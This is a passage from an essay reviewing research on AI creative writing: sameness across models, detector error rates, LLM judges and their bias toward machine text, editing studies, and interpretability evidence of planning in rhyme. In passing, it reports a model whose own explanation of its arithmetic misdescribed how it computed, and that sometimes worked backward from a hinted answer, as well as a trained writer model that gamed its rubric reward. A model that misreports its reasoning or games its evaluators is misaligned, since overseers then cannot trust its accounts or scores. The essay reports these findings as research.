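Millions of people use the same few models, so a habit that is harmless in one story can become tiresome across a whole market. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real users and a standard psychological test of creativity, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers compared models that different companies released around the same time by measuring the distance between their answers to the same prompt.

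On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between answers, where 0 means they have the same meaning, fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the users' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The direction of the trend didn't depend on which model represented each company. But the large decline comes from lists of uses for a shoe, and the small one from requests closer to actual writing. Patel and colleagues took one answer per model for each prompt and couldn't separate the effects of shared training data from those of companies training on one another's outputs.

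Models can produce similar ideas in different styles. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies and asked leading models to name the source of each. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 20% of those from the other eight companies. The explanations describe GPT's prose as hedged and aphoristic, Claude's as dryly witty with quiet story endings, and Gemini's as full of adjectives and clichés. Opus 5.5 attributed nearly everything by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, which fits reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs.

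### How detectors work, and how often they are wrong

An AI-text detector estimates whether a machine wrote a text. The best-known commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, are classifiers trained on many human and machine texts to tell the two apart. Other detectors, such as Binoculars, need no labelled examples and measure how predictable a text is to existing language models. On the StoryScope stories, a classifier trained on that collection scored 99.9%, while Binoculars scored 55.9%.

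A detector can flag human writing as AI, which is a false positive, or miss AI writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 machine texts, and neither made a mistake. With no errors in 200 human texts, the true false positive rate could still be about 1.5%. Larger tests are more informative. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages that the researchers had good reason to think were human-written. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human documents in English and caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts.

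Suppose a magazine receives 5,000 human stories and 500 machine stories a year, and its detector catches 97% of the machine ones. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag 485 machine stories and 50 human ones, so about one in eleven flagged stories would be human. At the false-positive rate in the web-page test, it would flag one human story every two years.

Detectors do worse on text in languages other than English, where Pangram 4 missed about 29% of machine-written texts, and on text that is only partly machine-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, and both rarely labelled one as AI. Also counting "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold. Fine-tuning can defeat detection, as when Pangram failed to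 flag most of the imitations of famous authors. A detector recognises the habits of the models it was trained on, so it labels machine text without those habits as human.

General-purpose models now detect machine text as well as the specialised detectors do. Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% of the machine texts in the test by Desai and colleagues, with one false positive among the 9,687 human documents. These models can also judge separately who had a text's ideas and who wrote its sentences. In one test, a person had retold a model's plot about a lantern and a firefly in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI, partly because of the stock moral at the end, and the prose to a person, partly because of the slip "mistook greatness with size".

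Language models can sometimes identify human authors from their prose. Desai and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access or list of candidates. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been made public. It recognised a new story by Joyce Carol Oates from its menacing subject and its clipped sentences, many of which begin with "For" or drop their subjects.

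Identifying authors from their prose works only for those whose work the model has probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 identified every story by authors whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, but 4% of stories by authors with no profile there. Each established author evidently has their own habits, as recognisable as a model's, but everyone who asks Gemini for a story draws on the same set.

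### Missing intention or misdirected training?

The two main possible explanations for these faults are that models have nothing to say or that post-training rewards whatever pleases a rater at a glance. Raters see one story at a time, so their ratings don't discourage repetition across stories. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, attributes the loss of variety to preference training and lists odd side effects, such as models that will not write unrhymed poetry.

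As with the morals that Kirsch noticed, we can test whether a lack of intention is the cause by looking at base models, which have no more intention than assistants do but haven't been through post-training.

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of one model, OLMo 32B, from the base model to the finished assistant. Each version continued 3,023 stories from The New Yorker, as well as some by amateurs. In the human endings to the New Yorker stories, about 20% of sentences expressed conflict, compared with 47% in the base model's endings and 7.5% in the assistant's. Emotionally neutral sentences made up 29% of the human writing, 13% of the base model's and 45% of the assistant's. The assistant's style varied from story to story about half as much as the human authors' did.

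These results suggest that post-training causes the blandness. But the base model wasn't a good substitute for a human writer. It overdid the conflict, and its style varied six times as much as the human authors'. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers what they thought of the endings, and couldn't tell which part of post-training was responsible.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) offer evidence that the sameness starts before fine-tuning. They asked the base model Llama 3.1 8B to complete a metaphor about time, and it compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same request, it called time a river in 87 of 100 attempts. Fine-tuning revealed the same preference even when the training examples included no metaphors about time. Adding one example that called time a sandwich didn't change this preference,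 and the model switched to the sandwich only after training on five to seven copies of the example.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that a model acquires its most common answers in pre-training, and that post-training reveals and strengthens them. They also found that models' answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after instruction fine-tuning, before any preference training. This counts against Alexander's account, which blames the raters. The evidence is weaker if the example answers used in fine-tuning came from older assistants that raters had already shaped, and developers often use existing models to write training data. Li and colleagues found that variety kept shrinking during preference training, and they cite work by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in AI stories to preference data. One-line metaphors are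 also a narrow test. A base model that can produce both the worm and the river metaphors hasn't lost its variety, and the friendly opening seems to prompt the cliché.

The Kenyan pupils had intentions, and many presumably had things to say, yet an examiner's rewards taught them a style that people now mistake for ChatGPT's. So writers with intentions can still write this kind of prose, and a lack of intention isn't needed to explain it.

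The small fiction model supports the same conclusion. Zierstek and colleagues started from a base model with 14 billion weights because they thought an assistant's habits would be hard to overwrite. They condensed about 6,000 out-of-copyright books into plans for the whole book, its chapters and its scenes, then trained the model to go from a prompt to a plan to the original prose. The trained model left questions open far more often than much larger assistants did, though nobody had given it a message to convey. Expert readers' change of mind about fine-tuned imitations also supports this conclusion. A defender of intention can reply that the novelists' intentions were indirectly responsible, since the model learned to withhold secrets by training on the work of people who had reasons for withholding them. That may be true, but it would mean that a text can benefit from intention even when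 the model that wrote it has none.

Zierstek and colleagues also scored how closely each chapter followed the model's own plan, and the score fell from 73% for the first chapter to 51% for the last. The model had not been post-trained as an assistant, so such training is unlikely to explain the drift. It looks more like a lack of what the undergraduate called narrative intent, a continuing grasp of what the text is meant to do, but it may only reflect a small model's difficulty in keeping track of a whole book.

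Training a much larger model in the same way would help to separate these possibilities. If the model kept to its plan for forty chapters and stopped explaining its themes, few flaws would remain in the text for a lack of intention to explain. If its sentences improved but its books still strayed from their plans, or if it kept adding lessons after training on novels that have none, the case that it lacks intention would be stronger.

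## Whether language models can judge and edit writing

When a chapter strays from the plan of its book, as the later chapters did in the novels that Zierstek and colleagues' model wrote, the obvious remedy is to replace it. That helps only if someone can tell whether the new chapter is better. In blind comparisons, people judge the texts. A machine that did all of a writer's work would need editorial judgement of its own, so researchers have tested how well models choose between texts and how well they edit them.

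### What a good judge is worth

A model can write ten versions of a page in the time a novelist takes to write one. How much the extra nine improve the result depends on who chooses among them, and can be calculated with a short formula.

We can measure the quality of each draft in standard deviations above or below the writer's average, so that a typical draft is at 0 and about one in six is above 1. The correlation r between a judge's scores and true quality is 1 if the scores track quality perfectly and 0 if they are noise. If quality and scores both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a draft that the judge places s standard deviations above average will be, on average, r × s standard deviations above average in quality.

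If the judge keeps the best-scored of n drafts, the expected s of that draft is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, and the expected gain in quality is r times that maximum. For ten drafts the expected maximum is about 1.54, so a judge with r = 0.1 raises expected quality by 0.15 standard deviations and a judge with r = 0.7 raises it by 1.08. A draft 0.15 standard deviations above average is better than about 56% of what the writer produces, and a draft 1.08 above average is better than about 86%.

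| Correlation with quality | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| r = 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| r = 0.7 | 0.39 | 1.08 | 1.76 | 2.27 |

Generating more drafts does little to make up for poor judgement. A judge with r = 0.7 gains more by choosing between two drafts than a judge with r = 0.1 gains by choosing among a thousand. Revision also depends on judgement. A program that replaces a sentence whenever its judge scores the new one higher will make changes no better than random if r is 0, and will make the text worse if r is negative.

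The gain is also small when the drafts hardly differ, because the standard deviation of their quality is then small. This limits models, whose answers to the same prompt are often similar. Researchers can't measure true quality directly, so they use the verdicts of experts or ordinary readers, who disagree among themselves.

### Near chance in 2025

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or ranks texts. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (April 2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu tested several of them on 4,729 pairs of texts from five collections. People had already decided which text in each pair was better. Some pairs compared AI text with human text. Others compared an award-winning author's writing with a trained writer's imitation of that author, or one chatbot's answer with another's.

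They also trained small judges, called reward models because developers can use their scores as a reward in training. They trained these models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited. The models learned to pick the edited version of each paragraph over the original, and to predict the quality scores, from 1 to 10, given to each paragraph before and after editing. The table shows how often several judges agreed with people, where guessing would give 50%.

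| Judge | AI text against human text | Award-winning author against imitator | Average of all five collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 47.7% | 40.9% |
| o1 | 25.8% | 68.7% | 51.7% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 100% | 47.3% | 65.0% |
| Reward model trained on edits | 99.8% | 67.3% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o did worse than chance because it chose the AI text in more than nine out of ten pairs of AI and human writing. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu describe a model comparing a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux with its own version of the same scene. Ernaux describes a dinner where the staff treat her and her father with contempt. The model's narrator announces "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The model chose its own version and praised its emotional depth. It preferred writing that explains its theme, a habit Kirsch had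 noticed in ChatGPT's stories.

The reward model's lead is less impressive than it looks. Pangram isn't built to judge quality, yet it beat every general-purpose model on average, so a judge could do well in these tests by recognising AI prose and voting against it. Without the collection in the table's first column, the reward model's lead over o3 shrinks from ten percentage points to about four. When people had written both texts, o1 and o3 did as well as the reward model.

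Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu then used the reward model to select edited drafts. They trained an editing model on the experts' corrections to find and rewrite weak phrases in a draft. It made 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a random edited version and the edited version that the reward model scored highest, without knowing which was which. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 2.26 for the original, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the highest-scoring edit.

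Selection therefore improved the average rank about three times as much as editing alone did, even though the random edits also had to outscore the original. The reward model predicted expert preferences better when its scores were far apart. An individual expert preferred the version it scored higher 55% of the time when the two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

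### Judging like with like

Three months later, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reported better results for ordinary models. The researchers paired stories written to the same prompt on a Reddit forum where readers vote for the stories they like. They dropped pairs with similar numbers of votes and pairs in which the more popular story was older, because older stories have had longer to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs for length, because the more popular story had been the longer one about 65% of the time.

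Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the readers on 73% of 2,480 pairs, and small open models did only a little better than chance. Reward models trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%, but their accuracy fell to about 72% when they were asked to reason before choosing. All the stories came from a forum for human writers, so a bias toward AI prose couldn't lower a judge's accuracy much. That probably explains part of the improvement over the April results.

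The gains shrank when Fein and colleagues tested new AI stories. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used a reward model to pick the best and worst of each set. If that model's scores had a correlation of 0.7 with quality, the formula predicts that the best and worst of 64 would be more than three standard deviations apart in quality. Yet 46 online readers chose the supposed best story only 57% of the time and the supposed worst 41% of the time. Claude did no better than chance. Either the reward model was worse at judging AI stories, or the 64 stories differed little in quality. Disagreement among readers would also have brought the split closer to even.

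Stronger models have since come close to experts on other kinds of text. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas written by AI systems. The experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.59 with those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Weaker models agreed less with the experts, down to 0.43 for a small Qwen model. By the formula, using a judge with r = 0.59 to choose from ten ideas gains about 0.9 standard deviations.

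The paper *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (November 2026) compared summary ratings from two LLM judges and a group of paid online workers with experts' ratings. The LLM judges agreed with the experts much more than the workers did on coherence, accuracy and relevance. On fluency, both the judges and the workers tended to disagree with the experts. But a small program that read the judges' internal states could predict the experts' fluency ratings fairly well. A model may therefore contain more information about the quality of prose than it uses when asked for a score.

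Judging an idea or a summary is in one respect easier than judging fiction, because the judge can ask whether the idea is sound or check the summary against its source. Zierstek and colleagues chose not to rely on LLM judges because they thought such judges couldn't reliably distinguish good creative writing from bad.

### The bias towards machine text

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) suggests that this caution is still reasonable. The study used 100 human stories from the same Reddit forum and 100 stories from five language models. People and an LLM judge scored every story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written it.

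People rated the two sets of stories about equally. They scored the AI stories slightly higher on authenticity and elaboration, and the differences on the other nine qualities were small enough to be due to chance. The LLM judge scored the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities and gave every one of them a perfect 5 on six, including creativity and originality. A magazine that used those six scores to draw up a shortlist would have to include every AI story, and the scores wouldn't help it choose the best one.

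The judge did little better on the human stories, where its scores did vary. Tutone and colleagues measured how closely the judge's ranking of these stories matched the readers', using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The creativity figure converts to an r of about 0.35 in the formula, though the conversion is rough because many scores were tied. Having the judge pick the best of ten stories would then raise creativity by about half a standard deviation and surprise by almost nothing.

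They also measured how predictable each story was to the judge, word by word. The more predictable the story, the higher the judge tended to score its originality and novelty. People linked creativity closely with novelty, originality and surprise, whereas the judge's creativity scores were most closely related to elaboration and unrelated to surprise. Language models tend to write stories with predictable words and plenty of detail, which helps to explain the bias.

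That result came from one judge, which scored each story separately on a five-point scale and so could give full marks to several stories instead of choosing between them. But the bias also appears when newer models compare texts directly. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), Li, Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, removed a section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, from published computer science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote replacements of about the same length, and the same two models judged them against the originals. The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

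Li, Jin and colleagues next had GPT-5.6 write a scoring rubric for each missing section. The machine's section scored higher than the researchers' own under every rubric.

They assumed the published section was better and didn't ask independent readers. Some researchers write badly, so a judge that preferred a model's conclusion may sometimes have been right, but it is much harder to believe that the model wrote better than the experts in every case. The problem lay in the rubrics, which listed the specific claims, methods and results that a section ought to mention. A model could therefore score well by cramming a summary of the whole paper into its conclusion, while authors lost marks for what they had deliberately left out.

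### Fitting a judge to expert work

Li, Jin and colleagues corrected the judge without collecting new human ratings, by revising the instructions that produce a rubric for each section. A second model examined the scores of the published and machine-written sections under those rubrics, studied the cases in which the machine-written section won, and rewrote the instructions to widen the gap in the experts' favour. It repeated this seven times with sections from only eight papers.

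On five other papers, the published sections' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the machine's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics gave higher scores to sections that kept to their purpose, selected material strictly and used few words. A good editor might give an author much the same advice, and the process found these criteria solely by comparing texts.

The rubrics seem to measure something about quality, although a search for criteria that favour humans could simply find ways to recognise human writing. Li, Jin and colleagues compared papers of three levels of quality with GPT-5.6's versions. The human lead was 1.39 points for the best papers, 0.95 for middling ones and 0.37 for the weakest. If the rubrics only distinguished human from machine writing, the lead should have been about the same at each level. The rubrics also need a capable judge. When the small model Qwen3.5-27B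 applied similar rubrics to stories and Wikipedia articles, it still placed the machine's text above the human's.

The researchers then trained that small model to write, with its score on the rubrics as the reward. In blind tests, they preferred the trained version to the original by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on story continuations. They noticed that the untrained model kept using poor similes, such as air that "hung over the table like a warm cloth". The tests were small, the judges wanted the method to work, and the trained model was compared only with its original version. The results show that training with a better judge can improve a model's writing, but not that the model writes as well as experts.

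### Editing scientific abstracts

Besides choosing between finished texts, an editor has to find what is wrong with a text and leave the rest alone. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the abstracts of 45 computer science papers, along with 45 AI-written abstracts of the same papers. A program measured 25 features of the prose, grouped into five qualities: agency (whether it is clear who does what), economy, structure, coherence and framing.

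The lower-scoring half of the abstracts rose from about the 27th percentile to the 47th on average. The higher-scoring half became about 5% more economical and about 14% less coherent, but did not change on most other qualities. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the models make bad abstracts average and good ones worse, which is fair for coherence but not for most other qualities.

The models seem to have moved abstracts part of the way towards their own usual prose, which helps a bad writer and does little for a good one. Replacing every abstract with an average one would give a more extreme version of this result, raising the weak half to the 50th percentile and lowering the strong half to it. An editor who could tell which abstracts were already good would have left them alone.

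The models also changed more than people do. Da Silva and colleagues took 200 human edits, each to a word, a phrase or a longer stretch, and asked the models to improve the same text. The models often altered whole sentences. They still did so more than people when told to keep to the size of the human edit, and keeping closer to it made them less useful on the weakest abstracts. An author who asks for a better verb may therefore have to check the whole paragraph for changes of meaning.

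People didn't do well on this test either. Experts in the field edited the same abstracts in recorded sessions, with money at stake, and the overall scores barely changed. On average, every type of human edit lowered the scores of the strongest passages. The scores may be a poor measure of editing. No reader rated the quality of the prose, and the editors were trying to satisfy reviewers who would compare their version with the original, whereas in some of the tests the models had a rubric listing the qualities the program would measure.

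### Rewriting business letters

*Can ChatGPT Do the Same?* (Janssen, Raven and colleagues, 2026), a study in the Journal of Writing Research, compared ChatGPT with three editors at a Dutch agency, each with more than 20 years' experience. The editors rewrote four business letters and emails of 13 to 29 sentences. They were told only to make each one good, because clients seldom ask for anything more precise. They read each text in full before changing anything, moved the main message to the top, added headings and replaced official phrases with everyday ones.

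ChatGPT rewrote the same letters with three prompts. The simplest was a request for a reader-friendly text. Another was a request to rewrite the letter at level B1, the intermediate level on the European scale of language ability. With the longest prompt, ChatGPT followed eight steps modelled on what the editors had done, from identifying the letter's problems to a final check.

The B1 prompt worked best. Janssen and colleagues found no factual errors in the letters ChatGPT wrote with it or in the editors' versions, and a program that measures the readability of Dutch scored the two sets about equally. The average clause had 9.9 words in the originals, 8.5 in the editors' versions and 7.2 in ChatGPT's B1 versions. With the simplest prompt, the average rose to 10.4.

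The simplest prompt also introduced mistakes. In a letter to employers about claiming benefits for a pregnant employee, ChatGPT began by congratulating the employer on the "upcoming expansion of your team". The original letter allowed applications between four and two weeks before the leave began, but ChatGPT's version set the deadline at both no later than four weeks before and no later than two. The eight-step prompt also led to errors, including one about who pays the benefits. Janssen and colleagues suspect that mistakes arose in the early steps, before the model reached the instruction to aim for B1.

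The successful prompt was short, but its writer had already done some of the editor's work by deciding what was wrong with the letters. The three editors had worked out for themselves that they should aim for B1. A client who knows only that customers keep phoning because they are confused would probably type something like the simplest prompt.

The comparison may slightly favour the editors, since Janssen and colleagues knew who wrote each version. They credit one editor, Ann, with preserving the content of the pregnancy letter. But her version omits the advice to agree on a return date and working hours, and the requirement that sickness before the leave be related to the pregnancy. ChatGPT's simplest version kept both points. The researchers ran the test in late 2023 and early 2024, so ChatGPT's errors came from a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. They took one answer per prompt,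 and no employer tried to follow the letters.

A newer model would probably avoid the blunder about the team. It is less clear that it would ask whether the letter should go out at all, as Hank, another of the editors, said he would with a real client. None of the tests of judging lets a model answer that neither text is needed.

### Judgement or a copy of it

Models trained to judge writing learn from records of other people's choices, such as editors' corrections, readers' votes and published papers. A critic can say such a model has no taste and only predicts what people with taste would choose. Fein and colleagues even tried prompts that asked models to predict which of two stories would get more votes on Reddit.

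A second version of the reward model by Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu shows how a model that judges writing can learn to score by reputation. They added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors to the training data, all scored 10, and 80 by trained writers who had published in literary magazines, all scored 7.5. The retrained model gave other passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while the best language models scored about 7, even with detailed instructions about what to write. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu take this as evidence that language models are far behind trained writers, but the gap partly reflects the training scores, since no one had assessed whether each award-winner's paragraph deserved a 10.

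Human editors also learn from other people's choices. An assistant at a publishing house sees what her boss accepts, and Fein and colleagues point out that American writing programmes set strikingly similar reading lists. We usually still credit the assistant with judgement if she can apply what she has learned to a manuscript her boss never saw and give reasons that fit it.

By this standard, the fitted rubrics of Li, Jin and colleagues are a modest success, since they worked on unfamiliar papers and separated good ones from weak ones. Teaching a judge to give good reasons is harder than teaching it to choose the better text. A judge choosing between two texts will be right half the time by luck, so rewarding it for the right answer also rewards some bad reasoning. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 12,000 comparisons that have critiques written by people and 48,000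 that record only the preferred answer. A helper model learned from the critiques which points a good assessment should cover, and the judge earned extra reward for covering them correctly. The judge's choices improved on all seven benchmarks, including LitBench and the writing-quality collection, but it still learned both its reasons and its choices from people.

How much this matters to a publisher depends on what it publishes. An agency that simplifies letters needs a judge that applies a known standard consistently, so a model that imitates its best editor would be good enough, and cheaper. A romance publisher could reasonably prefer a judge trained on its readers' past choices to an editor with more refined taste.

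It would have to keep updating the judge, though, because writers learn what a judge rewards. When Li, Jin and colleagues trained their model on the first set of rubrics, its score on those rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0, where 10 is the human level. Its score on a second set, which they had built to catch its remaining faults, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. The story-writing model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors, and the rubrics didn't penalise the longer sentences.

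The difference between judging writing and copying editors' preferences matters most in literary publishing. A literary publisher can survive many dull choices if it finds one remarkable book, so it needs to know how well a model judges the few best manuscripts, rather than how well its scores correlate with quality on average. Some of those manuscripts are unlike anything earlier editors accepted, and a model that copied those editors' preferences would be weakest on them. Human editors also reject strange and good books, but different editors reject different ones, so a writer can try another publisher. If every publisher used the same model, they would all reject the same books. To test whether a model can do better than copy, a researcher could mix manuscripts that most editors rejected but readers later admired with others that deserved rejection, and count how many of the good ones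 the model found.

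## Evidence about how a text was made

Blind comparisons and tests of judging both use finished text. An editor can read a good manuscript many times without learning whether its writer intended the qualities that make it good. To find out, researchers need process evidence, which means drafts, notes, keystroke logs or, for a model, a record of what happens inside it as it writes.

A writer with an aim has some idea of where the text is going, and that idea affects the words that lead there. Researchers have looked for the idea and its effect inside language models, mostly in rhyming verse, and for outward signs of them in how people type.

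### A rhyme set in advance

The last word of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the end of the first line and make sense. A system that produces one token at a time could write the same couplet by improvising until the final word and then picking one that rhymes, or by choosing the final word early and writing a line that leads to it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model answered, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers.

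Researchers couldn't tell from a model's artificial neurons how it had come to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", because a single neuron often does several unrelated jobs. So they trained a more readable substitute to reproduce the model's calculations using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound, and traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Some of the important ones were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

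The stand-in model is imperfect, so the researchers checked the result by changing the real model's internal state at the line break. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed the rhyming sound instead, the line ended in "jaguar", according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. When they added a feature for "green" from another poem, the line ended in "green". The ending changed only when they intervened at the line break.

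The target word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like". Without them, the comparison disappeared and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is the best evidence that the model was writing towards a word and hadn't merely stored it.

Lindsey and colleagues then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line on the inserted word 70% of the time. Some of the resulting lines are graceful, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which followed a first line about the moon's gentle light. Others are awkward, such as one in a rhyme about a bot named Claude, which says the bot "tried to be helpful and green".

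"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding planned words in only about half of the poems examined, and its method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The paper fairly calls its examples "existence proofs". Its example of a model planning to rhyme with "rabbit" shows that a model can choose a word several words in advance and write towards it, but not how often models do so.

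### Carrying a plan and using it

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, later tried simpler methods on more models, testing 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. They measured how a model's internal state at the end of a line differs between, say, lines that rhyme with "sing" and lines that rhyme with "light". Adding that difference to the model's state at the end of a new line changed the rhyme of the line it wrote next. Gemma 2 9B had completed a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the difference added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

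To test whether the earlier words in a line lead up to its rhyme, researchers deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to supply the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, though the effect was weaker in small models.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. They require an internal representation that causes a later word and also causes earlier words that fit it. Predicting a model's later words from its internal state isn't enough, because a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable without planning. Qwen-3 14B meets this standard on a small scale. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it produces "an" because it already represents "accountant", and suppressing that representation makes "an" less likely. Models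 with fewer than 2 billion weights always wrote "a".

The Qwen models did less well on couplets. They tended to represent the rhyming sound only near the end of the second line, which is closer to improvising than planning. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme, the largest model ended on the new one about 40% of the time, but the new line led up to that rhyme no better than the old line did. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Maar and colleagues, whose altered lines prepared for the new rhymes about as well as ordinary lines prepared for theirs. The two teams used different methods to change the rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen tested only one family of models.

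Differences between model families matter. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break in the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested. When they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did, and switched only when the researchers replaced the state at the rhyming word itself. In these two models, the state at the line break contained information about the rhyme but had almost no effect on it. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as big as the Gemma one.

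### Paragraphs and stories

Rhyme is convenient for studying planning because the position of the rhyming word is known in advance. Paragraphs and plots have no such fixed position, and the evidence of planning in them is weaker.

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph a small Llama model would write, using only the model's internal state at the paragraph break. They scored the results for similarity in meaning to what the model actually wrote, and their better method scored 0.55. Generating the paragraph without that state scored 0.20 with no context, 0.50 given the paragraph's first five tokens, and 0.82 given all the preceding text. So the state at the break held about as much information as the paragraph's first few words.

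Attempts to recover an outline of the whole text from the model's state just after the prompt usually yielded the general subject and few details. In another model, Gemma 2 9B, the next paragraph's topic was barely detectable before the paragraph break.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models with 24 to 32 billion weights write 500 stories each from the prompt "Write a long story". A language model marked 23,355 events in the stories and classified each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the surrounding world. Jung and colleagues could use the internal state of one of the four models at the end of an event to predict the kinds of at least the next four events, more accurately than by guessing from how common each kind is.

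A reader can make the same sort of guess, so this need not mean that the model has planned a plot. After two sisters quarrel over a will, something will probably happen between them. When the researchers compared predictions from the models' internal state with predictions based only on the text so far, the internal state had a clear advantage for the next event and none after that. They also tried pushing the models towards or away from events between characters. With OLMo this worked in both directions, raising the share of such events by 17 percentage points or lowering it by 24. With Gemma, pushing in either direction lowered the share and often wrecked the story.

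All these models are much smaller than today's leading ones. Planning for rhymes and single words generally increased with size within a model family, so the leading models may well plan further ahead. A model can also write its plan down as an outline that anyone can read, though Zierstek and colleagues' model didn't always follow its outline.

### A target without a reason

The "rabbit" features are a small example of what the undergraduate on the Effective Altruism Forum called narrative intent, a plan that controls the text. Chiang means something more by intention, which the experiments don't show. The prompt asked for a couplet, "grab it" limited the rhymes, and the carrot suggested a rabbit. When researchers inserted "green", the model wrote towards that instead, even where it spoiled the poem. A poet who ended on "habit" might have wanted the poem to be about compulsion, and would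 presumably have objected to "green".

A model's explanation of its reasons may not describe what it did. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to add 36 and 59 and explain how it did so. It described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in school. Inside the model, one set of features had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When given a hint about the answer to a harder problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer. People also give tidy but mistaken accounts of their decisions, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how a person or a model wrote a text.

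### Keystrokes and drafts

Researchers can't directly change the words a novelist has in mind, so they mostly study people's writing through records of the process. A keystroke log records the time and position of each insertion and deletion, so a program can replay the whole composition. Mikhaylovskiy could exactly rebuild 4,781 of 4,992 argumentative essays from their logs.

The replays contain information that the finished essays don't. Mikhaylovskiy measured how similar in meaning words were at a given distance apart, compared with the same words in random order. In one group of 612 essays, words 32 to 63 places apart were less similar than chance would predict after 20% of the writing time, but more similar than chance by 60%. The essays' longer-range connections therefore developed as people wrote, though the measurements don't show whether the writers intended them.

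A log is a poor guide to what a writer is thinking. If the freelancer writing about the maternity ward stops typing for forty seconds before a paragraph, she may be planning it, looking for a quotation, rereading the page or answering the door. If she later reads the whole draft, considers moving the finance director and decides to leave him where he is, the log won't record that decision, even though it may be her best editorial decision of the day.

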